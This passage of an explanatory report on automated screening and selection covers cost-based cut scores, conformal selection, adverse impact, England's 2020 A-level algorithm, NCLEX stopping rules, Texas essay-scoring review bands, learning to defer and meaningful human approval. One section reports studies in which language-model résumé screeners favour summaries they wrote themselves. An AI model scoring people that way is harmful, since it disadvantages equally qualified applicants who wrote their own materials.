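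An employer can still use the cost rule to check whether 1,000 places is the right number. With costs of 1 and 3, adding a second 1,000 places would reduce the total cost of errors by 1,000. Adding another 2,000 after that would increase it by 400.

### From a limit on errors

A third employer might want at most 20% of the people it advances to be unqualified. If it trusted the scores, it could calculate directly that it should advance all of Group A and about a third of Group B. Conformal selection can meet such a limit with any prediction model, even if the scores aren't calibrated. *Selection by Prediction with Conformal p-values* (Jin and Candès, 2022) presents the method for screening tasks such as hiring and drug discovery.

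A selection can exceed the limit even when confidence in each prediction is high. Jin and Candès show this with a set of molecules, about 3% of which were active against HIV. They used a standard method whose predictions are right at least 90% of the time on average across all molecules, and selected the molecules it predicted to be active. About 80% of those selected were inactive. When qualified candidates are rare, a small error rate among the many unqualified ones can produce more false acceptances than correct ones.

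Conformal selection takes three steps.

1. The employer sets aside some past applicants whose outcomes it knows and whom it did not use to train the model. These are the *calibration cases*.
2. The system gives each new candidate a *p-value*, which is small when few unqualified calibration cases scored higher than the candidate. In the version that worked best for yes-or-no outcomes, and leaving ties aside, it is (1 + the number of unqualified calibration cases with a higher score) ÷ (1 + the number of all calibration cases).
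3. The system ranks the candidates from the smallest p-value to the largest and applies the Benjamini-Hochberg rule, which dates from 1995. The candidate at rank k has a threshold of (error limit × k) ÷ (number of candidates). The system finds the last rank whose p-value is at or below its threshold, and selects everyone down to that rank.

Take ten candidates, 99 calibration cases and a limit of 20%.

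| Rank | Unqualified calibration cases with a higher score | p-value | Threshold | At or below it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.02 | Yes |
| 2 | 1 | 0.02 | 0.04 | Yes |
| 3 | 3 | 0.04 | 0.06 | Yes |
| 4 | 7 | 0.08 | 0.08 | Yes |
| 5 | 12 | 0.13 | 0.10 | No |
| 6 to 10 | 20 or more | Above 0.20 | 0.12 to 0.20 | No |

The system selects four. The thresholds are set this way because the chance that a candidate is unqualified and has a p-value of 0.08 or less is at most 0.08. Among ten candidates, that makes at most 0.8 such people on average, which is 20% of the four selected. Also selecting the fifth candidate would raise that limit to 1.3 unqualified people among five, or 26%.

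A candidate's result depends on who else applies. If ten weak applicants join the pool, all with p-values above 0.20, every threshold in the table halves and only the first two candidates still pass. It would be hard to explain to the third and fourth why these additional applicants made them lose their places.

The limit applies to the *false discovery rate*, the expected share of unqualified people among those selected. It holds on average over many rounds of selection, so two of the four people on one shortlist could still be unqualified. It doesn't limit false rejections. Jin and Candès suggest that an employer worried about those can reverse the method to limit the share of qualified people among the rejected. But even a low share can include most of the qualified applicants. When only Group A advances, 12% of the rejected applicants are qualified, but they make up 55% of all the qualified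 people who applied.

For the 10,000 applicants, the three methods compare as follows.

| What people decide | Who advances | False acceptances | False rejections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error costs of 1 and 3 | A and B | 600 | 600 |
| 1,000 places | A | 100 | 1,100 |
| An error limit of 20% | A and about 333 of B | About 267 | About 933 |

A board that sets the costs, the number of places or the limit has largely decided the cut score, even if a system calculates it. These inputs are also easier to debate in public than a cut score of 0.25.

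Jin and Candès tested their method on a public dataset of 215 applicants, using 86 to train the model and 43 as new candidates. They repeated the test on 100 random splits, limiting the average share of false acceptances to 10%, 20% or 50%. The method stayed within each limit, and at 20% and 50% its two better versions found almost all the qualified applicants. Lee and Zhang (2025), in *Leave-One-Out Stable Conformal Prediction*, used the same data to test a variant that uses every past case for both training and calibration. It selected more people and stayed within the limits they tried.

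The test shows that the method can work with little data. It is weaker evidence about actual hiring, because random splits of one dataset make the new candidates resemble the old ones. Jin and Candès also had to treat a job offer as a perfect indicator that an applicant was qualified.

### Candidates who arrive one at a time

Many employers review applications as they come in, and rerunning the method after each arrival can reverse an earlier decision. Liu, Xi and colleagues (2025), in *Online Conformal Selection with Accept-to-Reject Changes*, give an example with a limit of 10%. The first candidate has a p-value of 0.1 and passes. When a second arrives with a p-value of 0.2, the first candidate's threshold falls to 0.05 and neither passes. If the employer has already invited the first candidate to an interview, it can't easily withdraw the invitation.

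In Liu and colleagues' version, a selected candidate stays selected, while the others may still be selected later. The employer sets an error limit in advance, and each arrival gets a share of it. On 1,500 recruitment records with a limit of 20%, the method found about 80% of the qualified candidates among the first 200 arrivals, compared with about 10% for a simpler correction.

Shrinking shares put later applicants at a disadvantage. In the main experiments, each share was 1% smaller than the one before, so the 200th applicant's share was about a seventh of the first's, and at any given moment the 200th needed a p-value about seven times smaller to be selected. An employer could choose a flatter sequence, but the shares can't add up to more than one, so each person's share would still be small in a long queue.

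*Feedback-Enhanced Online Multiple Testing with Applications to Conformal Selection* (Lu, Huo and colleagues, 2025) presents a method that uses outcomes as they become known. When a candidate turns out to be qualified, the method makes the part of the error allowance used on them available for later candidates. It can handle delayed outcomes and outcomes known only for the people selected, both of which are normal in hiring.

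These methods require new candidates to resemble the calibration cases. Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Selection for Hierarchical Streaming Data*, relax this requirement for candidates from different groups, such as patients from several hospitals, by comparing each candidate with past cases from the same group and with cases from other groups. But the groups must still be interchangeable, and the order in which candidates arrive must be unrelated to how good they are. The second condition fails if the keenest and best-prepared applicants apply in the first week.

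### What the records leave out

The employer has to choose which outcome counts as "qualified", and no method can correct a poor choice. If the outcome is a job offer, as in the 215-applicant test, the system learns earlier recruiters' preferences, including their prejudices. A manager's rating after a year is closer to the work but depends on the manager. If the outcome is staying for two years, the system tends to favour people who have fewer reasons or chances to leave. A conformal guarantee applies to whichever outcome was chosen, so a system can keep false acceptances below 20% by that definition and still reject people who would have done the job well.

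The records are also selective, because an employer learns how people perform only if it hires them. Suppose the employer hires everyone in Group A and nobody else. It can check whether 90% of them are qualified, but it would never find out if the true figure for Group B were 70% instead of 50%, because each year's new records would again contain only people whom the system rated highly.

Selective records can also push the error rate above its limit. Jin and Candès warn that the documented candidates from last year may be more competent than this year's applicants. Suppose the calibration cases all passed an interview that removed most of the weak candidates with high scores. Only three unqualified cases, instead of 12, might then outscore the fifth candidate in the earlier table. That candidate's p-value would fall from 0.13 to 0.04, and the system would select them. The lower p-value would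 come from the interviewers' screening rather than from the score.

One remedy is to advance a few people from below the cut at random. If the employer interviewed 100 randomly chosen people from Group C and judged each one properly, it would expect to find about 20 who were qualified, give or take four. Finding 35 would be a clear sign that the scores were wrong. About 80 of the interviews would go to unqualified people, which is manageable for a large employer. An airline can't let people who failed the test fly its aircraft, so it would have to use a simulator.

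### Models that prefer their own writing

Scores can also be wrong because candidates now write differently. Many applicants now use language models to write their résumés, and employers use language models to read them. *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring* (Xu, Li and Jiang, 2025) tested whether a model favours text it wrote.

Researchers took 2,245 résumés written before AI writing tools became common and had several models write a new summary paragraph for each, so every pair of summaries described the same person. Each model then compared its own summary with the human one and picked the stronger. After statistical controls for writing quality, the larger models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3, favored their own summaries by 67 to 82 percentage points. A gap of 82 points means that the model chose its own summary about 91% of the time and the human one about 9%. Two smaller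 models had gaps of 28 and about 12 points, and the smallest model did not favor its own summaries.

Better writing probably explains part of the raw preference, and statistical controls can't fully remove its effect. Xu and colleagues therefore asked people to judge some of the pairs. The three models checked this way still tended to choose their own summaries even when the human judges preferred the human-written ones. Preferences between one model's text and another's were weaker and less consistent.

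In simulated shortlisting for 24 occupations, candidates were 23% to 60% more likely to be shortlisted when the model evaluating them had also written their summaries. Each simulated pool included five people twice, once with that model's summary and once with another, so the figures compare equally qualified applicants. They don't predict the advantage in a real labour market, where applicants use many different tools. The evaluators were also given only summaries, whereas a real screening system would normally receive work history and qualifications too.

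This bias affects each method differently. When the number of places is fixed, an applicant who used the right model takes the place of one who didn't. Under the cost rule, a score of 0.5 no longer means an even chance of being qualified. Conformal selection's error limit fails if the people in the calibration set wrote their own résumés and the new applicants did not, because the new applicants' scores are higher for a reason unrelated to their ability. If both groups used the tools to the same extent, the limit would still hold, but people who write their own résumés would be less likely to be selected.

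Telling the evaluator to ignore where a résumé came from reduced the gap from 82 to 61 points for GPT-4o and from 79 to 30 for Llama 3.3. Taking a majority vote with two small models reduced the gaps to between 23 and 30 points. But a gap can shrink just because the two weak models choose almost at random, and a smaller gap doesn't show that the panel picked better candidates. An employer could avoid much of the problem by not scoring the summary.

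### Adverse impact at different cuts

Moving a cut score changes the relative pass rates of demographic groups, even if the scores stay the same. Suppose two groups have normally distributed scores with the same spread, and one group's average is half a standard deviation below the other's.

| Cut score | Higher group passes | Lower group passes | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| One standard deviation below the higher group's mean | 84.1% | 69.1% | 0.82 |
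| At the higher group's mean | 50.0% | 30.9% | 0.62 |
| One standard deviation above it | 15.9% | 6.7% | 0.42 |

The ratio falls because a normal distribution thins quickly towards its end, so a shift of half a standard deviation removes a larger fraction of the people above a high cut than above a low one. An employer that halves its interview places therefore usually increases adverse impact without intending to.

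Under the *four-fifths rule* in the Uniform Guidelines, American enforcement agencies generally treat a group's pass rate as evidence of adverse impact if it is less than 80% of the highest group pass rate. Only the lowest cut score in the table satisfies the rule. With this gap between the groups, a procedure violates the rule if it passes fewer than about 81% of the higher-scoring group. A violation is not in itself illegal, because an employer can defend the procedure by showing that it is job-related and necessary for the business.

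The rule is crude. If six of ten men and four of ten women pass, the ratio is 0.67, but one more successful woman would raise it to 0.83. The Guidelines therefore let agencies discount differences that rest on small numbers of people, and act on differences too small to break the rule if they are statistically and practically significant. The result also depends on whether pass rates or failure rates are compared. At the lowest cut in the table, which satisfies the rule, members of the lower group are almost twice as likely to fail (30.9% against 15.9%). At the highest cut, they are only 1.1 times as likely to fail. For a test that nearly everybody passes, failure rates may be more useful to an employer.

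Since 1991, Title VII has prohibited employers in the United States from using different cutoff scores on employment tests by race, colour, religion, sex or national origin, so an employer can't solve the problem by giving each group its own cut. It can look for a better test, or lower the cut for everyone and tolerate more false acceptances.

*Diversifying conformal selections* (Nair, Jin and colleagues, 2025) offers a method that searches for the most diverse shortlist within a given error limit. Choosing a diverse subset of an existing shortlist can break that limit. For example, if one of four selected people is unqualified and the employer drops two qualified ones to improve diversity, the error rate rises from 25% to 50%. The method keeps the error rate within the limit on average, but on the same 215 applicants it achieved more diversity only as the limit rose. If diversity is measured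 by race or sex, an employer would need legal advice before using the method to choose people.

### England's A-level grades in 2020

The best-known failure of a computed standard was the grading of A-levels in England in 2020. A-levels are the exams that decide most university places there, and in March 2020 the government cancelled that summer's exams because of Covid-19. Ofqual, the exams regulator, asked schools to submit a grade for each student in each subject and to rank the students from strongest to weakest. The teachers' grades were much higher overall than the results of earlier years, so Ofqual used a statistical model to make them consistent with those results.

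For each subject at each school, the model started with the distribution of grades the school's students had achieved in the previous three years. It adjusted this distribution if the current students had done better or worse in their exams at 16 than their predecessors. It then assigned the resulting grades in the order of the teachers' ranking. In large classes, the grades teachers had proposed did not affect an individual student's result.

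This was a capacity rule applied school by school, with the number of places at each grade based mostly on the school's past results. Suppose nobody at a school had recently achieved more than a B in chemistry and one student in 20 had failed. If this year's class of 20 had earlier results similar to those of previous classes, its top-ranked student would get a B at most and its last-ranked student would fail, however much chemistry either knew.

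Ofqual published the results on 13 August. The model had lowered about 39% of the teachers' grades, mostly by one grade. Strong students at schools with weak records and students at improving schools were most at risk of losing grades. Very small classes kept their teachers' grades because they had too few past results to use, and classes of up to about 15 received grades that combined the teachers' and the model's. Independent (fee-paying) schools tend to have smaller classes, so they benefited more from this exception. The share of A and A* grades rose by 4.7 percentage points at independent schools and by about 2 points at state comprehensives.

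Students who lost university places could not appeal on the ground that their own grade was wrong. Ofqual published a route for appeals based on mock exams on 15 August and suspended it within hours. Protests and threats of legal action followed, and Scotland had already abandoned a similar scheme. On 17 August Ofqual let every student have the higher of the teachers' grade and the calculated one. Its chair, Roger Taylor, later told MPs that it had been a mistake to believe the public would ever accept the scheme.

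The model kept national results close to those of earlier years, as ministers had asked. Abandoning it raised the share of A and A* grades from about a quarter in 2019 to about 38%, and universities had to find room for many more students who had met their offers. But a stable national distribution was a goal for the system as a whole, and it gave a student who had worked for two years no reason to accept a grade that depended on the results of earlier students at the same school.

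## Automatic decisions with a review band for uncertain cases

A computer decides each result on the NCLEX, the exam that nurses in the United States must pass to get a licence. The computer uses a cut score that people set and, unlike the model that graded England's students in 2020, works from the candidate's own exam answers. The exam has worked this way since April 1994, when it became adaptive, according to *Investigation into Decision Rules for NCLEX Candidates Who Run Out of Time* (Julian and Bontempo, 1996).

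### The nursing licence examination

In an adaptive exam, the computer re-estimates the candidate's ability after every answer and picks a next question that should be neither too easy nor too hard. Ability and difficulty are measured on the same scale, in units called *logits*. A candidate has a 50% chance of correctly answering a question whose difficulty equals their ability, and a 73% chance if the question is one logit easier.

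The official explanation, NCLEX's *Computerized Adaptive Testing (CAT)*, gives three rules for ending the exam:

- **Confidence.** The computer stops once it is 95% certain that the candidate's ability is above or below the passing standard.
- **Maximum length.** If the candidate reaches the last permitted question without a clear result, the computer drops the 95% requirement. A final estimate at or above the standard passes, and anything lower fails.
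- **Time.** A candidate who runs out of time before answering the minimum number of questions fails. If they have answered enough, the final estimate decides.

Suppose the standard is 0 and the computer estimates a candidate's ability at 0.4, with a standard error of 0.25. The 95% confidence interval, from −0.09 to 0.89, includes the standard, so the exam continues. If more answers reduce the standard error to 0.2 and leave the estimate at 0.4, the interval runs from 0.01 to 0.79, and the candidate passes.

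Candidates close to the passing standard may never get a clear result. In NCSBN's *NCLEX Exam* (2013), a video transcript from the National Council of State Boards of Nursing, the computer first checks for a result at question 60, and the confidence interval for one candidate's ability still includes the standard at question 250. If a candidate has an even chance of answering each question correctly, the interval extends about 0.51 logits either side of the estimate after 60 questions and 0.25 after 250, because quadrupling the number of questions only halves the uncertainty. A candidate whose final estimate is barely above the standard passes, even though the chance that their true ability is above it is little better than even.

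NCSBN sets the passing standard by the modified Angoff method and reviews it every three years, according to *NCLEX-RN Passing Score 2026* (Chen, 2026), a guide from an exam-preparation company. The guide puts the current standard at 0.00 logits for registered nurses and −0.18 for practical nurses, and estimates that 85 to 90% of exams end under the confidence rule.

The NCLEX is a *computerized classification test*, which can stop as soon as it can sort a candidate into a category. Another common stopping rule, the sequential probability ratio test, compares two hypotheses, for example that the candidate's ability is 0.3 logits above the standard or 0.3 below it. On a question whose difficulty is at the standard, the chance of a right answer is 57% under the first hypothesis and 43% under the second, so each right answer multiplies the odds of the higher ability by 1.35 and each wrong one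 divides them by 1.35. If the testing body accepts a 5% risk of error each way, the odds must reach 19 to 1 for either hypothesis before the test stops. On such questions, the candidate therefore passes once they have ten more right answers than wrong ones, and fails once they have ten more wrong than right.

Neither rule sends uncertain cases to a person. That is reasonable for a test of this kind, because an examiner rereading the same answers would have no more evidence than the computer, while another 20 questions would provide some. Job applications are different because the employer can't keep questioning 10,000 people, but a recruiter can get more evidence about an uncertain case by reading a portfolio or phoning a referee.

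### When a review is worth its cost

The review band is the range of scores that the system passes to a person. C. K. Chow, who worked on machines that read printed characters, derived the best place for the band's edges in *On Optimum Recognition Error and Reject Tradeoff* (1970). His machine could leave a smudged letter unidentified. Chow called this a "reject", but this section uses "review" because "reject" is confusing in a discussion of job applicants.

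The rule compares the cost of a review with the two expected costs that set the earlier cut: (1 − p) × the cost of a false acceptance for advancing an applicant, and p × the cost of a false rejection for rejecting them, where p is the applicant's score. If the reviewer never errs, the system should send a case for review when

the smaller of the two automatic costs > the cost of a review

For the same 10,000 applicants, we assign a loss of 1 to each false acceptance, 3 to each false rejection and 0.3 to each review. Ten reviews then add up to the same loss as three false acceptances.

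| Group | Score | Advance | Reject | Review | Cheapest | Cost for the group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (1,000) | 0.9 | 0.1 | 2.7 | 0.3 | Advance | 100 |
| B (1,000) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 0.3 | Review | 300 |
| C (2,000) | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.3 | Review | 600 |
| D (6,000) | about 0.033 | 0.97 | 0.1 | 0.3 | Reject | 600 |

The total is 1,600, compared with 2,400 if nobody reviews anything and 3,000 if people review every application. Errors fall from 1,200 to 300. Those 300 are 100 unqualified people in Group A who advance and 200 qualified people in Group D whom the system rejects.

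More generally, the system should advance anyone for whom 1 − p is at most 0.3, reject anyone for whom 3p is at most 0.3, and send everyone with p between 0.1 and 0.7 to review. This band extends 0.15 below the old cut of 0.25 and 0.45 above it. A higher review cost narrows the band from both sides. The cost of the best automatic decision peaks at 0.75, when p is 0.25, so a review that costs 0.75 or more is never worthwhile.

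An employer with too few staff to review the whole band has to choose which files they read. If recruiters can read only 1,000 files, a review saves more in Group C (0.3) than in Group B (0.2), even though applicants in Group B have an exactly even chance of being qualified. Group C is closer to the cut, so the expected loss is high whichever way the system decides. Closeness to 0.5 is therefore the right measure of uncertainty for choosing files only if the two errors are equally bad.

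### Reviewers who make mistakes

Real reviewers err, and their mistakes have the same consequences as the system's. Suppose a reviewer gets 20% of cases wrong. Each review then costs

0.3 + 0.2 × (3p + 1 − p) = 0.5 + 0.4p

For Group B this comes to 0.70, more than the loss of 0.50 from advancing them, so review is no longer worthwhile. For Group C it comes to 0.58, slightly less than the loss of 0.60 without review, so review is barely worthwhile.

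| Who gets a review | Total with a faultless reviewer | Total if the reviewer errs in 20% of cases |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 2,400 | 2,400 |
| Group C | 1,800 | 2,360 |
| Groups B and C | 1,600 | 2,560 |
| Everybody | 3,000 | 5,800 |

An employer that assumed its reviewer made no mistakes and sent both Group B and Group C for review would do worse than if it had no reviewers. Reviewing everybody would be far worse, because the reviewer would reject 180 of the 900 qualified people in Group A and advance 1,160 of the 5,800 unqualified people in Group D.

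The review band shrinks quickly as reviewers make more errors. At an error rate of 20% it runs only from about 0.19 to 0.36, and at 30% it disappears. Group B is worth reviewing only if the reviewer errs in fewer than 10% of cases, which is a demanding standard for judging a stranger from an application form. A later section covers the evidence on how accurate human reviewers are.

These figures assume that the scores are calibrated, every review costs the same, a correct decision costs nothing, and the reviewer's decision replaces the system's. They also assume that the reviewer is equally likely to err on qualified and unqualified people, and on applicants with any score. The assumption that the reviewer's errors are independent of the score is probably the weakest. If an application is hard for a system to assess because the applicant has written little, a person may find it hard too.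 If the reviewer is wrong in 25% of the cases in Group C instead of 20%, each review there costs 0.65, and the employer should review nobody.

### Hybrid marking in Texas

Since December 2023, an automated scoring engine has marked all the essays and short written answers in English on Texas's school tests, the State of Texas Assessments of Academic Readiness (STAAR). The engine learns to imitate human markers from essays they have already marked, and the state distinguishes it from generative AI such as ChatGPT. The Texas Education Agency's *Scoring Process for STAAR Constructed Responses* (2023) requires that at least 25% of responses then go to human markers, who don't see the engine's score and whose own score stands. People mark all the answers to the Spanish-language tests.

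The minimum of a quarter still applied in September 2026, according to Texas Public Radio's *After rescoring STAAR exams, 11 Texas districts seeing A-F grades improve* (2026). The fullest account of which responses go to people is the Texas Education Agency's *Texas STAAR RLA Spring 2024 Administration*, a technical report on 9.69 million responses to reading and language arts tests. Human markers scored 28.2% of them, for these reasons:

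| Reason for human marking | Responses | Share of all |
|---|---|---|
| The engine's confidence was low | 1,588,547 | 16.4% |
| Random check | 926,506 | 9.6% |
| Unusual wording or scores | 222,471 | 2.3% |
| All | 2,737,524 | 28.2% |

The low-confidence responses form a review band. A separate statistical model estimates how likely the engine's score is to match a human's, and the 10% of responses with the lowest estimates go to a person. The share in the table exceeds 10% because two versions of the engine were used, and a response went to a person if either version flagged it. The contractor had retrained the engine a few days after testing closed, using some of that spring's answers.

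The review band caught the right cases, since the engine did about as well as a second human on ordinary answers but clearly worse on those it flagged. On randomly chosen short answers, the engine matched the final human score 87.1% of the time, while two human readers matched each other 84.8% of the time. On low-confidence answers, the engine's rate fell to 72.5%, while the humans' fell only to 78.9%. The comparison is slightly biased in the engine's favor because an expert settled some of the final scores where two readers disagreed.

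The humans' own drop of six points, and of about twelve on essays, counts against the independence assumption. Answers that were difficult for the engine were also difficult for people, though less so. A deployer that measured its reviewers on a random sample would therefore overestimate how well they handle answers in the review band.

Newer systems seem to have trouble with similar cases. *Designing Reliable LLM-Assisted Rubric Scoring for Constructed Responses* (Tang, Ambrose and Cheng, 2026) compared how four instructors and GPT-4o, an older language model, marked a small sample of 20 handwritten physics answers. The model agreed with the instructors more on very good and very poor answers than on those in the middle, where markers must award partial credit. The instructors and the model also became more consistent when a checklist replaced a general description of each skill, which suggests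 that a clearer mark scheme can reduce the need for review.

Random checks show the agency how often the engine is wrong on answers it scored with high confidence. The review band can't show this, since it provides human scores only for answers the engine flagged. The checks don't cover responses that the engine gives zero with no human marking. These are essays of eight words or fewer, essays that mostly copy the question or passage, and a few other kinds of response. In spring 2024, these rules covered about one essay in ten, and 9.6% of third-graders' essays got zero for being too short. Most of these zeros are surely deserved, but the rules amount to automatic rejection, and the random sample can't show how often they are wrong.

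The engine's confidence in a mark also doesn't show whether a student's result is in doubt. A student might need 21 marks to reach the next performance level and get 20. If the engine was confident about the essay, nobody reviews it, even though one more mark would change the outcome. Another student with 35 marks may get a human marker for an essay whose score can't affect their level.

Texas recently added a second band to deal with this. Since December 2025, the Texas Education Agency has automatically rescored essays when a student's total is within one point of the next performance level. A state law, House Bill 8, requires automatic rescoring by hand for certain reading tests from the 2027–28 school year, but the agency started early (Texas Education Agency, *Automatic ECR Rescoring for Students One Point from the Next Performance Level*, 2026).

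The change followed complaints from school districts, whose state ratings depend heavily on these tests. Dallas sent in more than 5,000 tests for human rescoring in 2025, and about a third came back with higher scores, according to the Austin Chronicle's *Making the Grade*. But districts choose which tests to send and have good reason to pick those that look undermarked. Human markers also disagree with each other often enough that a second reading would raise many scores even if a human had done the first. David DeMatthews, a professor of educational policy interviewed by the Austin Chronicle, considered the results concerning but not decisive evidence against the engine.

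In a later episode that is easy to misread in the same way, the state gave extra credit to about 27,200 students in September 2026, which improved the ratings of five districts and nine schools. Texas Public Radio reports that the scoring engine had not scored any of those answers. They were typed words and numbers marked by fixed rules, and the state corrected the marking of cases such as "ferst" in place of "first".

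The state limited human marking to about a quarter to save money. A redesign in 2023 gave the tests six to seven times as many written answers, and marking them all by hand would have cost up to $20 million more a year. Between 2023 and 2024 the agency cut almost 10,000 of about 15,000 temporary markers and saved about $9.8 million. In Chow's terms, the state set the size of the review band from its budget, without weighing how much harm a wrong mark does.

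### Learning to defer

The Texas engine refers an answer to a person when the two are likely to disagree, which assumes that the person will do better. *Learning to defer* drops that assumption and trains a system on where people actually do better.

Suppose half of Group B sent a portfolio of work, and the reviewer errs in 5% of those cases and 35% of the others. The average is still 20%, so under the earlier calculation, the system would advance all 1,000 people without review. But reviewing someone with a portfolio has an expected loss of 0.3 + 0.05 × 2 = 0.40, compared with 0.50 for advancing them without review. Reviewing those 500 people would reduce the total loss by 50. For the other 500, review has an expected loss of 1.00, twice that of advancing them. Because all 1,000 have the same score, a review band based only on the score can't separate people with portfolios from those without.

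To find such differences, the developer needs past cases that record both the true outcome and a person's decision. In training, the system can advance a case, reject it or pass it to a person. Training penalizes it for its own errors on the cases it decides, and for the review and any error the person made on the cases it passes on. *Predict Responsibly* (David Madras, Toniann Pitassi and Richard Zemel, 2018) set out this approach and argued that a system should take account of the strengths and biases of whoever decides the remaining cases. *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (Hussein Mozannar and David Sontag, 2020) gave the approach a firmer mathematical basis.

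Training the system together with its review band can also change what the system is good at. If recruiters judge portfolios well, the system need not learn to judge them and can use its limited capacity to separate the remaining applicants more accurately. Training the system alone and adding the band afterwards does not encourage this specialisation.

The requirements are hard to meet in selection. An employer rarely has human decisions on a broad sample of applicants, and it learns the true outcome only for people it hired. Reviewers also change. If the only recruiter who can assess engineering portfolios leaves, the system will keep sending the portfolios to a successor who can't. And a reviewer who receives only difficult cases may judge them differently than they judged the mixed files in the training data.

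### Systems that may advance but never reject

Texas re-marks the work of students who fall just short of a level, but not of those who just reach it. A deployer can similarly use *one-sided automation*, which lets the system advance people but leaves every rejection to a person.

In the running example, the system would advance Group A, and staff would read the other 9,000 files. If the reviewers made no mistakes, the total cost would be 100 + 9,000 × 0.3, or 2,800, compared with 1,600 for the two-sided band. The whole difference comes from Group D, where the employer spends 1,800 on reviews to prevent 200 false rejections that it valued at 600. This arrangement has the lowest total cost only if a false rejection is more than nine times as bad as a false acceptance. That may be true of a visa to attend a parent's funeral, but probably not of an invitation to a first interview. Where false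 acceptances are the greater danger, as with airline pilots, the deployer should reverse the rule and let the system fail people but never pass them.

Canada's immigration department uses one-sided automation for visitor visas. It began with two pilots in 2018, for online applications from China and India, and in 2022 expanded to visitor visa applications from all other countries outside Canada. The system sorts applications using rules that the department derived partly from officers' past decisions. If it classes an application as routine, it automatically finds the applicant eligible. An officer still checks whether anything else, such as a criminal record, bars the person from entering, and makes the final decision. For all other applications, an officer also decides eligibility. The department says the system never refuses an application or recommends a refusal.

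A fast lane that makes only favourable decisions can still harm the people left outside it, depending mainly on whether places are limited. Canada doesn't limit the number of visitor visas, so quickly approving one traveller takes nothing from another. But if an employer has 1,000 interview places and its system advances the 1,000 people in Group A, the other 9,000 get no interview, including 1,100 who are qualified, even though the system never rejected anyone.

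Officers' time is also scarce. If each file takes 20 minutes, 10,000 files take 3,333 hours. If automation removes a tenth of the files and staff time stays the same, officers can spend 22 minutes on each remaining file. But if managers respond to the faster processing by cutting staff time by a fifth, officers have under 18 minutes per file, and people outside the fast lane get less review than they did before.

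The lane can also change what officers expect. In the example, one in five applicants is qualified, but only about one in eight of those left after Group A is removed. An officer who knows that the easy approvals are gone may come to suspect every remaining file, even though half of the applicants in Group B, which officers still review, are qualified. Hiding the classification from officers helps only partly, because they can work out that the routine cases are missing.

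A department could test for this effect by randomly assigning officers to two groups for a few months. One group would review ordinary files mixed with files eligible for the fast lane, and the other would review only ordinary files. The department would then compare how often each group refused the ordinary files. With 2,000 ordinary files per group and refusal rates of around 30%, chance alone would rarely produce a gap of more than three percentage points.

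Even if officers pass that test, the lane protects some qualified applicants more than others. Suppose officers wrongly refuse 20% of qualified applicants, which without the lane means 180 people in Group A and 220 elsewhere. The lane spares the 180 and leaves the 220 no worse off. But if most of Group A comes from one country, qualified applicants from that country face a much lower risk of wrongful refusal than equally qualified applicants from others. A system that learned from past approvals is likely to favour the kinds of traveller whom officers already approved most readily.

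### Wider gaps between groups

The same difficulty can arise with a two-sided band. Passing uncertain cases to people usually raises a system's average accuracy on the cases it keeps, but it can also widen existing gaps in accuracy between groups. Jones, Sagawa and colleagues found this pattern in five image and text datasets in their 2021 paper, *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups*. For some groups, accuracy fell as the system passed on more cases.

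Some invented figures show how that can happen. A system decides about 1,000 people from each of two groups.

| | First group | Second group | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confident decisions | 800, of which 760 right | 400, of which 200 right | 1,200, of which 960 right |
| Uncertain decisions | 200, of which 140 right | 600, of which 400 right | 800, of which 540 right |
| Accuracy if it decides all | 90% | 60% | 75% |
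| Accuracy if it keeps only the confident ones | 95% | 50% | 80% |

Overall accuracy rises by five points, but the gap between the groups grows from 30 points to 45. The system does badly on the second group because it is often wrong about them with high confidence. Jones and colleagues found this problem especially in systems that relied on a misleading association. One of their datasets contains photographs of celebrities in which blond hair is much more common among women, so a system trained to recognise hair colour tends to misjudge blond men, sometimes with high confidence. Similarly, a hiring system might treat an unbroken career as a sign of competence. It could then reject people who took time off to raise children without sending their applications to a recruiter.

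These results cover only the decisions the system makes itself. The 600 uncertain people from the second group go to a reviewer, and if the reviewer is good, the whole process may treat both groups more equally than the system alone would. But those 600 people also wait longer for an answer, so a deployer should compare how often each group goes to review as well as how accurate the decisions are.

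Later work offers some remedies. *Classification with Abstention but without Disparities* (Nicolas Schreuder and Evgenii Chzhen, 2021) describes a way to adjust an existing system's decisions to meet limits on differences between groups and on how many cases go to review. *Fair Selective Classification via Sufficiency* (Joshua Lee, Yuheng Bu and colleagues, 2021) aims for scores that mean the same thing in every group. In the running example, applicants who score 0.5 would be qualified equally often in every region. The paper shows that when scores have this property, sending uncertain cases to review improves performance for all groups. An employer can check for the property only if it has enough outcomes from each region.

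Jones and colleagues also found that the harm largely disappeared when they trained a system to be about equally accurate for every group before it set any cases aside. By that measure, the Texas engine looks fairly safe. On random samples of two-point short answers, it matched the human score 78.1% to 78.8% of the time in each of seven groups, including Black, Latino and white students, students from poorer families and English learners.

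## Human approval of every decision, and when it is real

A review band leaves the clear cases to the system. An employer uneasy about that can require a recruiter to approve every result before an applicant advances or is rejected. The system then has very little autonomy on paper, but how much it has in practice depends on what the recruiter does with each of the 10,000 files in the running example.

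### Approval, veto, override and rubber-stamping

A decision that requires approval cannot take effect until a reviewer approves it, whereas a *veto* stops a decision that would otherwise take effect automatically. Either arrangement may let a reviewer override the system. *Rubber-stamping* is approving a recommendation without considering the case.

A reviewer's rate of agreement with the system doesn't show whether she is rubber-stamping. If a recruiter reads 50 files and agrees with all 50 recommendations, every approval is real. A recruiter who doesn't read the files hasn't really approved anything, even if she overrides every tenth recommendation to make her record look independent. If the screen offers only a "confirm" button, even a careful reader isn't really approving anything, because she can't refuse.

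Human involvement is meaningful only if five conditions are met. The reviewer must have the authority to change the result herself. An assistant who can only pass objections to a manager does not have that authority. She must be competent to judge the job and interpret the score. Someone who reads 0.2 as two out of ten, rather than a one in five chance of being qualified, will misjudge everyone in Group C. She needs information beyond the score, such as the application, and enough time to read it. She must also consider the case. An employer can supply the first four conditions, but the fifth is up to the reviewer and is the hardest to observe.

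The ICO applies a similar test. It asks whether a person can really influence a decision before it takes effect, and has the authority, discretion and competence to change it. An appeal therefore doesn't count as involvement in the original decision, however careful the person who hears it.

### What the Information Commissioner found

The ICO gathered evidence for *Recruitment rewired* from about 30 employers between March 2025 and January 2026. Most of them thought their tools only supported decisions, because hiring managers looked at the scores on a dashboard and chose by hand who went forward. But the employers couldn't consistently show what stopped managers from relying too heavily on the scores when there were many applications. The ICO frequently saw signs that managers were unlikely to look at the scores or answers of the weaker candidates.

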